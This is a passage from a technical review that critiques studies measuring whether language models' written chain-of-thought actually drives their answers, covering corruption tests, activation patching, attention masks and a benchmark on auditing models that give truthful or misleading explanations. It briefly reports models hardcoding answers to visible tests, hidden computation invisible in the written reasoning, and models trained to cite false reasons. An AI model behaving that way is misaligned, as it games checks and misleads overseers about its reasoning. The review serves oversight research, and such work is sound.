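Ye and colleagues computed NLDD from logits, but log-probabilities do just as well because they give the same margin. Their version of the formula has one more ingredient. They divide each margin *m* by a constant S, the standard deviation of the model's final-token logits on a set of clean examples, so that models with different logit scales can be compared. Computing S takes the scores of the whole vocabulary, which would rule out an interface that returns only the top few. But S is the same for the clean and the corrupted reading, so it cancels:

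(m_clean/S − m_corrupted/S) / |m_clean/S| = (m_clean − m_corrupted) / |m_clean|

This removes a requirement but also means S doesn't improve the comparison between models. Ye and colleagues propose S as a safeguard because one of the three models, Gemma-2-9B, compresses extreme logits. The ratio already cancels any compression that shrinks every margin by the same factor, and dividing by a constant can't undo compression that shrinks large logits more than small ones.

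So two log-probabilities per reading are enough, provided the interface returns both tokens. The strongest wrong token is always first or second on the list, but the correct token may be missing, in which case the researcher can only bound the margin. Suppose the top five log-probabilities after a corruption range from −0.2, for a wrong answer, down to −6, and the correct token, 95, is missing. Its log-probability is at most −6, so the margin is at most −5.8. With a clean margin of 3, NLDD is at least 293.

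The test requires more than logit access. The researcher also needs prefill to insert the corrupted chain where the model treats it as its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues filter out surprising corruptions using perplexity, which rises as the average log-probability of the tokens falls, so the filter requires an interface that scores supplied text. Without one, a researcher could skip the filter or use another model's scores, but would then not know how surprising the edit was to the model under test.

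The candidate answers must also differ in their first token. If a model splits 95 into 9 and 5, the answers 95 and 96 start with the same token, so a margin measured at the first token can't detect a change from one to the other.

The method can use log-probabilities instead of logits, but it needs more than logits alone, so the claim that it is "applicable to any model with logit access" is inaccurate. Basu and Chakraborty list it among the methods that can't be used on closed models, and offer their own sentence-removal test as the alternative. They are right about models that return no scores.

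The study's other measurements, linear probes and comparisons of a middle layer's activations from step to step, do need the model's internals.

### Three models on three tasks

The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Gemma-2-9B, and each task had 100 samples. In Dyck-n, the model tracks a string of open brackets and supplies the next closing one. PrOntoQA asks whether a statement follows from rules about made-up categories, such as wumpuses and zumpuses. GSM8K, also used in earlier tests, consists of math word problems. The corruptions were small: a stack depth of 2 became 1, "Every wumpus is a zumpus" became "No wumpus is a zumpus", and 15 × 2 was given as 32 eggs instead of 30.

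Each cell gives the NLDD, followed by the model's accuracy before and after the corruption.

| | Dyck-n | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 (64% → 61%) | 20.6 (100% → 92%) | 96.7 (100% → 75%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.5 (47% → 42%) | 84.3 (100% → 50%) | 96.1 (100% → 56%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.5 (0% → 0%) | −52.5 (99% → 78%) | 61.5 (100% → 70%) |

The paper's text swaps the PrOntoQA scores that both of its results tables give for Llama and DeepSeek. The tables give different scores for Dyck-n. Llama scores 3.0 in the first and 0.6 in the second, where its confidence interval includes zero. DeepSeek scores 9.5 in the first and 8.0 in the second.

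Ye and colleagues put the most emphasis on Gemma's result on PrOntoQA, where the model has an accuracy of 99% and a score of −52.5. The negative score means that corrupting the written reasoning made the model surer of the right answer on average. They interpret the result as "complete causal disconnection" from the reasoning, but that can't be right as it stands. Corrupting the reasoning would have no effect on a model that ignored it, so such a model would score about 0.

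One possible reason is that a negation introduced by the corruption makes the model more likely to answer "False", regardless of the argument. In the paper's sample question, the corruption changes "every" to "no", and the right answer is "False". Scoring the true and false questions separately would show whether this happened.

The accuracy figures make the result even stranger. If they cover the same runs as the score, about a fifth of Gemma's right answers turned wrong. Each of those runs should have a score above 100, since the wrong token overtook the right one. For the average to be −52.5, the remaining runs must average below −90, so their margins roughly doubled. The average would then combine two groups of runs that reacted in opposite ways, and it would not describe either group.

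On Dyck-n, Gemma got every answer wrong, but a probe on its activations could recover the stack depth, the number of brackets still open, with 82% accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude that models can represent what a task requires without using it. This may be true, but the evidence is thin, because the written steps state the depth ("Seen {, depth 2") and the researchers took the activations from the end of each step. The probe may have picked up the depth just stated in the text.

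### Small margins and missing steps

Dividing by the clean margin makes the score unstable when that margin is small. A chain whose margin drops from a clean value of 0.125 to −3 scores 2,500, and one such chain in a hundred adds 25 points to the average. Ye and colleagues excluded only margins below 0.000001, which removes little more than exact ties. They also ran the models in bfloat16, a number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. For logits of that size, a margin of 0.125 could be rounding error alone.

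This may explain some of the wide intervals, such as the 95% interval from 69 to 122 around Llama's GSM8K score of 96.7. Reading logits removes sampling noise within each question, but questions still differ, and a ratio can exaggerate those differences. Reporting the median, or the average loss of margin before dividing, would be safer.

Large margins cause a different problem, because NLDD can be high even when the probability of the right answer barely changes. If corruption halves a margin from 12 to 6, NLDD is 50, but the probability falls only from about 99.999% to 99.75%. Whether this counts as a large effect depends on what the researcher wants to know. It may show that a step contributes to the computation, but it would rarely change the answer a user sees.

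Deleting the later steps also makes a low score ambiguous. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be relying only weakly on step *k*, or that earlier steps could have already determined the answer. For example, if a chain has reached 95 by its second step, corrupting a third step that checks the sum may have no effect, even though the model would have used the check if it had needed to.

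High scores can be ambiguous too. A corrupted chain that stops at step 2 of 8 contains a mistake and also lacks the last six steps. The test should therefore compare it with a clean chain cut at the same step, so that the score for step 2 doesn't include the effect of losing the later steps.

It is also unclear which runs the scores include. Ye and colleagues say that every NLDD value is computed only from runs where the model answers correctly with its reasoning intact. Gemma has 0% accuracy on Dyck-n, so it should have no score there, but it has one of 12.5. The accuracy figure and the condition may use different definitions of a correct answer. The formula also allows negative clean margins, so the score could instead come from wrong answers that the corruption made slightly worse.

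### Where the answer settles

Ye and colleagues applied the corruption at each step in turn and looked for a "reasoning horizon", the step beyond which the reasoning has little effect on the answer or even harms it. They place it consistently at 70 to 85% of the chain's length, and suggest that the remaining 15 to 30% could be cut. Their own table shows much more variation:

| Task (steps) | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
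|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8) | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Dyck-n (12) | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA (16) | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

The nine values average 82%, but only three fall between 70 and 85%. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps to cut. The horizons marked in the paper's appendix plots match the table in only one of the nine cases. For Llama on PrOntoQA, the plot marks step 1, while the table lists step 16. These figures don't establish a constant horizon, though the idea of a horizon may be sound.

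Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for something similar without corrupting anything. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, closed it off, and added a phrase that makes the model answer at once. For each cut, they recorded the answer and the probability of the model's most likely next token. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this probability most. For the sum, the probability might be 0.30, 0.35, 0.93 and 0.95 after successive sentences, which would put the boundary at the third sentence.

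The rise was usually abrupt. On competition-style mathematics, the largest single jump in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On average, the boundary came nearer the middle of the chain than the end, but its position depended mostly on the model. Google's Gemma 4 often settled after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. These averages cover only chains where reasoning clearly mattered, because Scalena and colleagues dropped any problem the model could already solve without it. They make a universal horizon of 70 to 85% look less likely, although Ye and colleagues used different models, tasks and methods.

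This test needs even less from an interface than NLDD does. It requires only prefill, including the marker that ends the reasoning, and the log-probability of the single most likely token. It also has the first-token problem. In about 9% of cases on average, a different answer began with the same token as the final one, and Scalena and colleagues discarded those chains. Testing a chain of *n* sentences takes up to *n* + 1 runs, which they consider too slow for routine use.

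Scalena and colleagues call everything after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Their own check suggests this is slightly overstated. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 95% of the time, but when they altered half, it kept its answer only 72% of the time. Altering enough of the later text can evidently change the answer. The same alterations before the boundary changed many more answers, leaving 61% and 27% intact, but in that condition the researchers had also removed the later text, where the model might have found the correct numbers again.

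### Letting the model carry on

NLDD and the commitment boundary both force the model to answer when it would normally have kept writing. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step and deleted the rest, as Ye and colleagues did, but then let the model continue. Both studies included Gemma-2-9B and GSM8K.

Ye and colleagues found that Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 100% to 70% when a reasoning step was corrupted, with an NLDD of 61.5. When Jia and Mu let the model continue from the corrupted step, it gave a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. It reached the right answer without mentioning the error 94.5% of the time and openly corrected the error 1.6% of the time. The split between silent and open recovery depends heavily on how the researchers instruct the model that sorts the responses, but the 3.9% figure doesn't, because it counts wrong answers.

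The questions and corruptions weren't identical, so the 30% and 4% figures are only roughly comparable, but they are easily consistent. If Gemma has to answer right after "6 + 9 = 16", it has little to use except the mistake and the question, but if it can keep writing, it goes back to the question and redoes the sum. NLDD measures how much a step matters to an immediate answer, which on easy arithmetic seems to overstate how much the step matters in ordinary use.

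The share of corrupted steps that led Gemma to a wrong answer was higher on harder tasks, at 22% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 41% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Jia and Mu checked that the type of edit wasn't responsible for the increase. Changing numbers in the multi-step arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases, about 16 times the rate for GSM8K. Du and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models without corrupting any steps. Nearly all responses to problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, had at least one consequential step, but far fewer did on GSM8K.

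Jia and Mu's version needs prefill but no logits. It is less precise than a log-probability, but it measures what the model ends up doing.

### Steps with a backup

The problem of earlier steps that already settle the answer has a partial remedy. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, corrupt each step twice, once after the intact earlier steps and once after earlier steps whose numbers they have also altered. Each time they ask for the answer immediately and read the probability of the model's original answer. Their True Thinking Score averages the two effects, ignoring their signs:

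TTS = ½ (|effect with intact context| + |effect with altered context|)

Suppose the third step of a chain checks that 36 + 59 is 95. With the earlier steps intact, corrupting the check lowers the probability of 95 only from 0.95 to 0.93, because the model can rely on those steps. With the earlier steps altered, the same corruption lowers it from 0.60 to 0.20. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. Testing only with the earlier steps intact would have given 0.02, making the check look useless.

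By this measure, most steps still have very little influence. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6, a much larger open model. Only 6.4% of one smaller model's steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3. The score seems to reflect real influence, because deleting the lowest-scoring half of one large model's steps preserved most of its accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

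The scale a researcher chooses can change whether a step counts as influential. The margin's fall from 12 to 6 gave an NLDD of 50 but changed the probability by only about 0.0025. If the effect were equally small with altered context, the step would be decorative by Zhao and colleagues' threshold. They also force an immediate answer, so their score doesn't show whether the model would have recovered by writing more.

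A method can read its result from the output and still require the ability to modify the model's weights. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) also scores a step by the change in the model's confidence in its answer, which can be read from a log-probability. However, it produces that change by altering the model's parameters, aiming to disturb the computation behind the step rather than its wording.

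### Logit scores against expert labels

FaithCoT-Bench, the comparison of detectors by Shen and colleagues, included two scores based on logits. The first, answer tracing, follows the probability of the final answer *a* as the reasoning C grows:

Δ_i = p(a | C_1:i) − p(a | C_1:i−1)

Shen and colleagues expect the answer's log-probability to generally rise during faithful reasoning. Their score needs only that log-probability after each stretch of reasoning, and nothing has to be corrupted. But the trend is a questionable test of faithfulness. Scalena and colleagues found that confidence usually jumps at a single sentence and then stays level, which could happen even if the model relies completely on that sentence. Confidence can also climb steadily when the model chose its answer at the start, because the text keeps hinting at that answer.

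The second score, information gain, doesn't involve the answer. It compares how uncertain the reasoning text is without the question Q and with it:

IG = −Σ_i p(c_i | C_1:i−1) log p(c_i | C_1:i−1) + Σ_i p(c_i | C_1:i−1, Q) log p(c_i | C_1:i−1, Q)

Here *c_i* is the *i*-th token of the reasoning. To compute this, a researcher has to submit the same reasoning twice, with and without the question, and get the probability of every reasoning token each time. A high value should mean that the reasoning depends on the question, but it does not show that the answer depends on the reasoning.

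The formula is also flawed because it can give a negative information gain when the question makes a token easier to predict. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, sums −p log p over every token that could come next, but this formula includes only the tokens that did. For a single token, −p log p is largest when *p* is about 0.37. If the question raises a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.37, its term rises from 0.23 to 0.37, and the information gain is −0.14.

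Both scores agreed poorly with the experts' labels. Shen and colleagues tested two open models on four datasets and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Answer tracing had a negative kappa, meaning less agreement than expected by chance, in seven of the eight model-dataset combinations. Information gain had kappas from −6 to 9. By comparison, the better of two methods that ask a language model to judge the reasoning reached 46 on logic questions for both models.

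Shen and colleagues conclude that token probabilities alone are not enough to tell faithful reasoning from unfaithful. This is probably true, but the experts' labels favour the judging models, which read the same text as the experts and looked for much the same things. A logit score measures something the experts couldn't see, so when it disagrees with their labels, either could be wrong. To settle this, researchers would need reasoning chains whose influence on the answer they had established in some other way.

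The benchmark also included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights are not public. The columns for answer tracing and information gain are empty for both models.

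## Text edits and activation patches compared on the same questions

Two systems could produce identical next-token logits for every possible input text, even though one adds numbers and the other looks up each reply in an enormous table. Given 36 + 59, both would write "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9" and answer 95.

Output tests can measure input influence in both systems, since changing 59 to 58 changes the answer to 94 in each. They can also measure step influence, and if changing the written 15 to 16 produces 96 in one system, it does so in the other. When an influence comes from the prompt, such as a hint, output tests can also determine whether the model disclosed it. But "carry the 1" describes a method, and that description could be true of the adder and false of the table even though their outputs match.

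Output tests can only partly show which route a system took to its answer. Editing the question and the reasoning separately shows which of them can change the answer, but not which one the system used when both pointed to 95. One adder might read the 15 from the written reasoning, while another might recompute it from the question and use the written value only when the two disagree. Every edit would have the same effect on both adders, so no output test, even one that reads logits, can identify the mechanism.

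Someone with access to the internals could tell the adder from the table, because only the adder stores a carry. Overwriting that carry would change the adder's answers to many sums in a predictable way.

Outputs are enough to tell two systems apart when the systems respond differently to some input and the tester tries that input. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, models trained to repair code learned to hardcode answers to the visible tests. They eventually passed nearly all of those tests but only about 32% of hidden ones. A language model can also combine calculation and lookup, as Barez and colleagues say Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds.

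### The same step, edited and patched

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied a text edit and an activation patch to the same reasoning steps. Their problems are chains of lookups among made-up names, so the model can't know the answers from training. An invented example has these facts:

- The friend of Blen is Grunkum.
- The teacher of Grunkum is Tarvo.
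- The teacher of Sodrin is Melka.

Asked for the teacher of Blen's friend, the model writes "Step 1: Grunkum" and "Step 2: Tarvo", then answers Tarvo. In a counterfactual version of the prompt, Blen's friend is Sodrin. If the model uses Sodrin at step 1, it should answer Melka, Sodrin's teacher.

For the text edit, the researchers replace Grunkum with Sodrin in the reasoning, delete everything after it and let the model continue. For the patch, they leave Grunkum in the text but overwrite the activations at that name, at one layer, with those recorded when the model wrote Sodrin in the counterfactual run. They then let the model continue again. In both cases, they count a success only if the final answer is Melka. This is stricter than counting any change, because a patch that merely disrupted the computation would rarely produce Melka.

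The full set had 250 problems, 50 at each length from two to six lookups, with a counterfactual for every step. The researchers kept only the problems that a model answered correctly in the required format, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Intervention | Share giving the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Edit the written step | 88.2% |
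| Patch the step at layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch the step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt and let the model reason afresh | 83% |
| Apply the step's patch at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

The patch had no effect by layer 20 of 36, presumably because information about the name had already passed to later tokens in earlier layers. When the researchers patched in a name from an unrelated problem, the model gave that name as its answer in only 1 to 15% of cases. These controls are strong evidence that most of the written steps influence the answer.

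Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared the two methods case by case at layer 8. Only the edit produced the predicted answer in 111 steps, and only the patch did in 14, so the edit's success rate was 11.4 percentage points higher. The gap was 20.2 points for chains of two lookups and 6.6 for chains of six. Patching succeeded 75 to 79% of the time at every length, so the gap narrowed because editing became less effective. These figures imply that editing succeeded at least 95% of the time on the shortest chains and about 84% on the longest.

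For Qwen3-1.7B, patching succeeded in 54.8% of cases and editing in 67.6%. The paper reports a gap of 9.9 points, although these figures differ by 12.8, perhaps because not every case could be matched. Patching success fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six, and editing success was 9 to 19 points higher at every length. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's reasoning turns into narration as problems get harder. But editing also succeeded at most about half the time on the longest chains. A weak model may act on the new name and then make a mistake in a later lookup, which both tests would count as a failure.

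### Does editing overstate faithfulness?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also conclude that text edits overstate faithfulness, and they advise treating text-edit scores as upper bounds. The evidence for this conclusion is much weaker than the evidence that the steps matter.

Editing a name changes the activations at every layer, but a patch at layer 8 leaves the earlier layers as they were, so information about Grunkum can still reach later tokens from them. The patch at layer 4 should let less of this information through, but it did only slightly better, so this is probably not the whole explanation. The names also vary in length. If one name has three tokens and the other has two, the researchers line up the ends and cut the patch short, which can leave part of the original name in place, whereas a text edit always replaces the whole name.

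The control that patches the prompt suggests how much these problems matter. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat its 83% as the most that patching could achieve. The model can find the answer only in the facts, so changing the relevant fact should nearly always change the answer unless the model makes a mistake in a later lookup. Editing the written step reached 88.2%, so the 83% seems to reflect a limit of patching more than a limit on the step's influence.

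Dividing 76.9 by 83 gives 93% (the paper reports 96%), which is higher than the success rate for editing. This correction is rough because patches may fail at different rates on facts and on steps, but failed patches could account for the entire gap. A fairer comparison would use only names with the same number of tokens and patch several layers at once.

The researchers also worry that after an edit the model may simply be rereading its altered text. But rereading a written step is a way of using it, and someone monitoring the reasoning would want the answer to depend on what is written. Both interventions make the step conflict with the question, so neither shows that the model needed the step in the original run.

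Edit scores are not upper bounds in general either. In 14 cases the patch succeeded where the edit failed, and a model may correct an edited step that it would normally rely on.

### Patching whole chains of thought

Another patching study appears to contradict the result for Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced activations across the reasoning with those from a prompt without it, one layer at a time. They measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer, and compared it with the drop from patching the same number of random positions elsewhere:

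index = max(0, reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and patching elsewhere lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The average index for Qwen3-4B was 0.0000, which could mean the model bypassed its reasoning completely.

However, they patched facts, sub-questions and evidence supplied with 20 StrategyQA questions, not the model's own reasoning. The index is also zero whenever patches elsewhere, including in the question itself, do at least as much damage. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues add that patching the reasoning at one layer can miss information that reached other tokens at earlier layers. The index can therefore be zero even when the model uses the text. On 20 maths problems with worked solutions, the index for an older model, DialoGPT-large, ranged from 0 to 0.87. The paper's summary also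 gives the same figures in every column for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, which looks like a copying error.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched in the opposite direction. They inserted the activations from a single token of a chain of thought into a run where the model had to answer the same problem directly. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of GSM8K problems with reasoning and 8.7% without it. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 that the model's own chain of thought had got wrong.

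That 99.5% reflects the best of many attempts for each problem. The researchers tried every token of the reasoning at about half the layers, so a 200-token chain in a 32-layer model would give about 3,200 patches. Average success rates ranged from 18% to 33%, depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced the activations in successful patches with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% still led to the right answer. With thousands of attempts per problem, random vectors might also solve most problems at least once.

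The patches often worked by making the model write out its reasoning despite the instruction not to. Replies with full reasoning were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for bare answers. Patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, while patches from the numbers in a calculation succeeded 13.2% of the time. Many patches may therefore have restarted the reasoning instead of delivering a finished solution.

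*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) gives some support for this interpretation. On a set of 32 word problems, patching in activations from a different problem also moved the model's direct answers towards the answers it gave with reasoning, though less than patching in activations from the same problem.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that a linear probe can predict from a single token's activations whether they will recover the answer in a new run. But an activation that can lead to the right answer in a new run may have had no influence in the original one.

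Searching over many patches can also produce results that fail on retesting. In their study of appeals to authority, Li and colleagues patched activations from runs without the hint into runs with it. They looked for places where this restored more of the correct answer's margin when the hint had changed the answer than when it hadn't. An initial scan seemed to find such places, but the difference reversed when they patched the selected places and when they used held-out questions. Adding the hint to the prompt had given a much clearer result, changing 48 correct answers to the wrong ones the hint suggested.

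### Blocking the path from prompt to answer

An attention mask stops chosen tokens from using information from others. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses masks to separate the influence of the prompt P on the answer A from that of the chain of thought C. One mask stops the answer tokens from reading the prompt, and another stops them from reading the reasoning. The paper then measures how far each mask moves the answer's probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two distributions are identical:

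direct effect = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )
necessity = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

Suppose a model gives the answer 95 a probability of 0.95 normally, 0.90 with the prompt blocked and 0.30 with the reasoning blocked. If we group all other answers together, the direct effect is about 0.02 and the necessity is about 0.96, so the answer depends mostly on the reasoning.

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mask to make a model answer from its reasoning, and explains how masking the question differs from deleting it from the text. The model first computes the activations for "carry the 1" with access to the question. Deleting the question makes the model recompute them without it, while a mask keeps the original activations and blocks only the direct path from the question to the answer. Masking requires control over the model's internal computation, which a text interface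 doesn't give.

The mask also keeps any information about the question that those activations hold but the words don't express. For example, the activations at "carry the 1" could already contain the answer, 95. The answer would then pass through the reasoning's tokens in a form that a person reading them couldn't see.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives evidence that models can do this sort of hidden computation. In the paper, filler text such as counting helps Qwen3-235B multiply four-digit numbers. In one setting, blocking attention between the filler tokens lowered accuracy more than blocking their attention to the question. The model seems to build on results computed at earlier filler tokens, although a reader would see only counting.

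Hidden information of this kind may matter less on easier tasks. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a different science question but kept the original written reasoning. The answer changed in about 36% of cases without the mask and 2% with it, so little information about the new question seems to have reached the answer through the reasoning's activations. The results were worse on true-or-false questions, where the mask has to leave the statement visible. Masking combined with extra training raised the share of changed answers on those questions from 38% to 48%.

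To check its measures, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 54.3%. Gradient-based measures, which compare the answer's sensitivity to prompt tokens and reasoning tokens, also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The necessity measure wrongly ranked the DeepSeek model as more faithful. This may be because a model can still copy the answer from the hint when its reasoning is hidden, even if that reasoning acknowledged the hint.

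Comparing two models is a weak check, since a meaningless measure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. Also, whether a model acknowledges a hint shows what it discloses, while the masks are meant to measure the route it takes to its answer. The paper prefers the gradient measures, partly because the direct effect becomes unreliable when a model gives its answer a probability near 1.

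The paper calls the mask-based measures "black-box proxies" because they compare only output probabilities, but applying the masks still requires access to a model's internals. A researcher without the weights would have to use a different, open model, and the necessity score would then measure how that model uses the reasoning.

An alternative test for hints needs only prefill and output scores. In an arithmetic task, the researchers changed the hinted number either in the prompt or where the reasoning repeated it, and compared how far each edit moved the answer's probabilities. As ordinary reinforcement learning went on, the prompt edit increasingly had the larger effect. Both the text edits and the gradient measures indicated that the model relied more on the prompt after ordinary training than after the paper's modified training.

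### The case for validating reasoning from inside

Barez and colleagues argue that white-box methods are the best way to validate a chain of thought. A model may follow several lines of computation at once, while the text describes only one. They also share the concern that text edits give the model reasoning it would not have written. They want researchers to find the activations that correspond to each written step, alter them, and measure the effect on later steps and the answer. A chain that passes this test is causal but may still be unfaithful if it leaves out other important influences.

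They think the need is urgent because many researchers already rely on unvalidated reasoning. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and estimate that 21.7% make central claims that depend on the text reflecting the model's computation. For medical papers, the figure was 14 of 35.

They also admit that validation using a model's internals is difficult. An intervention can change more of the meaning than the researcher intended, especially when the computation is spread across many components. Detailed methods often scale poorly, while those that need less compute, such as probes, give coarse or only correlational results. Most methods work on one token at a time, but a reasoning step usually spans many. Models also have redundant routes to an answer, so if a researcher blocks one, another can take over. A patch that leaves the answer unchanged therefore doesn't prove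 that the model wasn't using the patched route.

White-box methods are preferable for questions of mechanism and for the part of route that text edits can't test. The case for preferring them is weaker for step influence, because the lookup experiment gives little reason to trust an activation patch over a text edit.

To reduce the work involved, Barez and colleagues suggest training a verifier on pairs of chains, one that the model used to reach its answer and one that is plausible but unused. The aim is for the verifier to recognise unused reasoning from its wording, but they leave open whether it would learn anything meaningful. It could not work in every case, because an adder that reads the 15 from its written chain and one that recomputes it from the question write exactly the same words.

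## Whether internal access helps predict a model's decisions

Internal access should also help an auditor predict what a model will do next. Suppose a car dealer uses a language model to decide which cars to buy, and an auditor wants to know the model's rule. The auditor computes gradients, finds that the word "used" has a strong effect, and correctly predicts that the model will buy any used car. But the auditor didn't need the gradients if asking the model to explain a purchase would have produced the answer "because it's used."

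*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. Elicitation means getting information from a model by prompting it. In a study that doesn't control for elicitation, a tool can get credit for information that a good prompt would have revealed. The *Pando* benchmark controls how much the models' own explanations reveal, then measures how much each tool improves predictions.

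### A hidden rule for buying cars

In the car-purchase scenario, a model reads ten fields describing a car and answers yes or no. Brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition have two possible values each, and year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price are numbers. The hidden rule is a decision tree, which checks one field after another until it reaches an answer. A tree of depth 1 might be "buy if the car is used". A tree of depth 4 uses four fields and contains 15 checks, each of which can have its own threshold.

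For each rule, Zhong and colleagues trained a separate copy of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on 100,000 examples. They kept only the copies that followed their rule more than 95% of the time. Two other scenarios, choosing films and flagging policy violations, used the same format.

The models also differed in the explanations they learned to give. A third learned to add a truthful reason, such as "yes, because the condition is used". Another third made the right decisions but took their reasons from a second tree that shared no fields with the real one, so a model that decided by condition might cite colour. The rest learned to answer only yes or no. There were 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation, or 720 in total.

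The test for each model had four steps:

1. Record the model's decisions on 100 cars.
2. Show GPT-5.1 ten of these cars, chosen at random, with the decisions. Add at most one other kind of information, such as a tool's output for the same ten cars.
3. Have GPT-5.1 write down the rule it infers.
4. Have GPT-4.1 apply that rule to the other 90 cars, and count how often it matches the model.

To ask a model for its reasons, the researchers prefilled its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because", depending on its decision. They then gave GPT-5.1 the next ten tokens it generated.

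### What improved the predictions

The table gives the average percentage of unseen decisions that each approach predicted correctly. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into token scores as if that layer were the last.

| Added to the ten examples | Truthful explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
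| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| Vote among possible trees (no language model) | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

Asking the models worked better than any internal tool when they explained themselves truthfully. It was only 1.4 points better than the examples alone for models that had learned no explanations, and 1.9 points worse for models that had learned misleading ones. Relevance patching scored about the same for all three kinds of model. It beat the examples alone by 4.7 points for models with no explanations and by 3.7 points for those with misleading ones. These gains are modest, since each average has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way.

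The other internal tools added little. Zhong and colleagues found that scores with these tools were within about one point of scores with the examples alone, except that circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs, scored 2.3 points lower with truthful explanations. Its output was so long that the researchers had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens, and it may have distracted GPT-5.1 more than it helped.

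Relevance patching also helped less when the rule was a deeper tree. Without explanations, it raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4% for trees of depth 2, but only from 57.2% to 60.8% for depth 4, where guessing would get about half right. It was better at showing which fields mattered than where their thresholds lay. GPT-5.1's rules scored 78.4% for naming the right fields with relevance patching and 61.6% without it, a much larger difference than in accuracy. Knowing that price matters isn't enough to predict a decision if the cut-off could be $30,000 or $60,000.

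With only three examples, relevance patching led by about ten points, and the lead narrowed with more examples. Internal access therefore partly made up for a lack of queries.

The program in the last row of the table uses no internals, yet it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching when the explanations were misleading. It generates 200,000 possible decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and predicts by a vote among the rest. Its one advantage over GPT-5.1 was that its programmers knew the rule was a decision tree. That knowledge helped nearly as much as the best internal tool, but an auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't have it.

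### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can improve predictions. Let D be the examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new car and Y the model's decision about it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which also sees the new car:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

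The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the description of the car. If the explanation states the whole rule, no uncertainty remains, so even a perfect tool can't improve the prediction. If the tool provides 0.005 nats of new information (a fair coin toss has about 0.69), the gain is at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points.

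In the proof, the best predictor always picks the more likely answer. If the chance of a yes is η, this predictor is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. The tool can therefore raise accuracy by at most the average amount it moves η. Pinsker's inequality then limits that average amount in terms of the information the tool provides.

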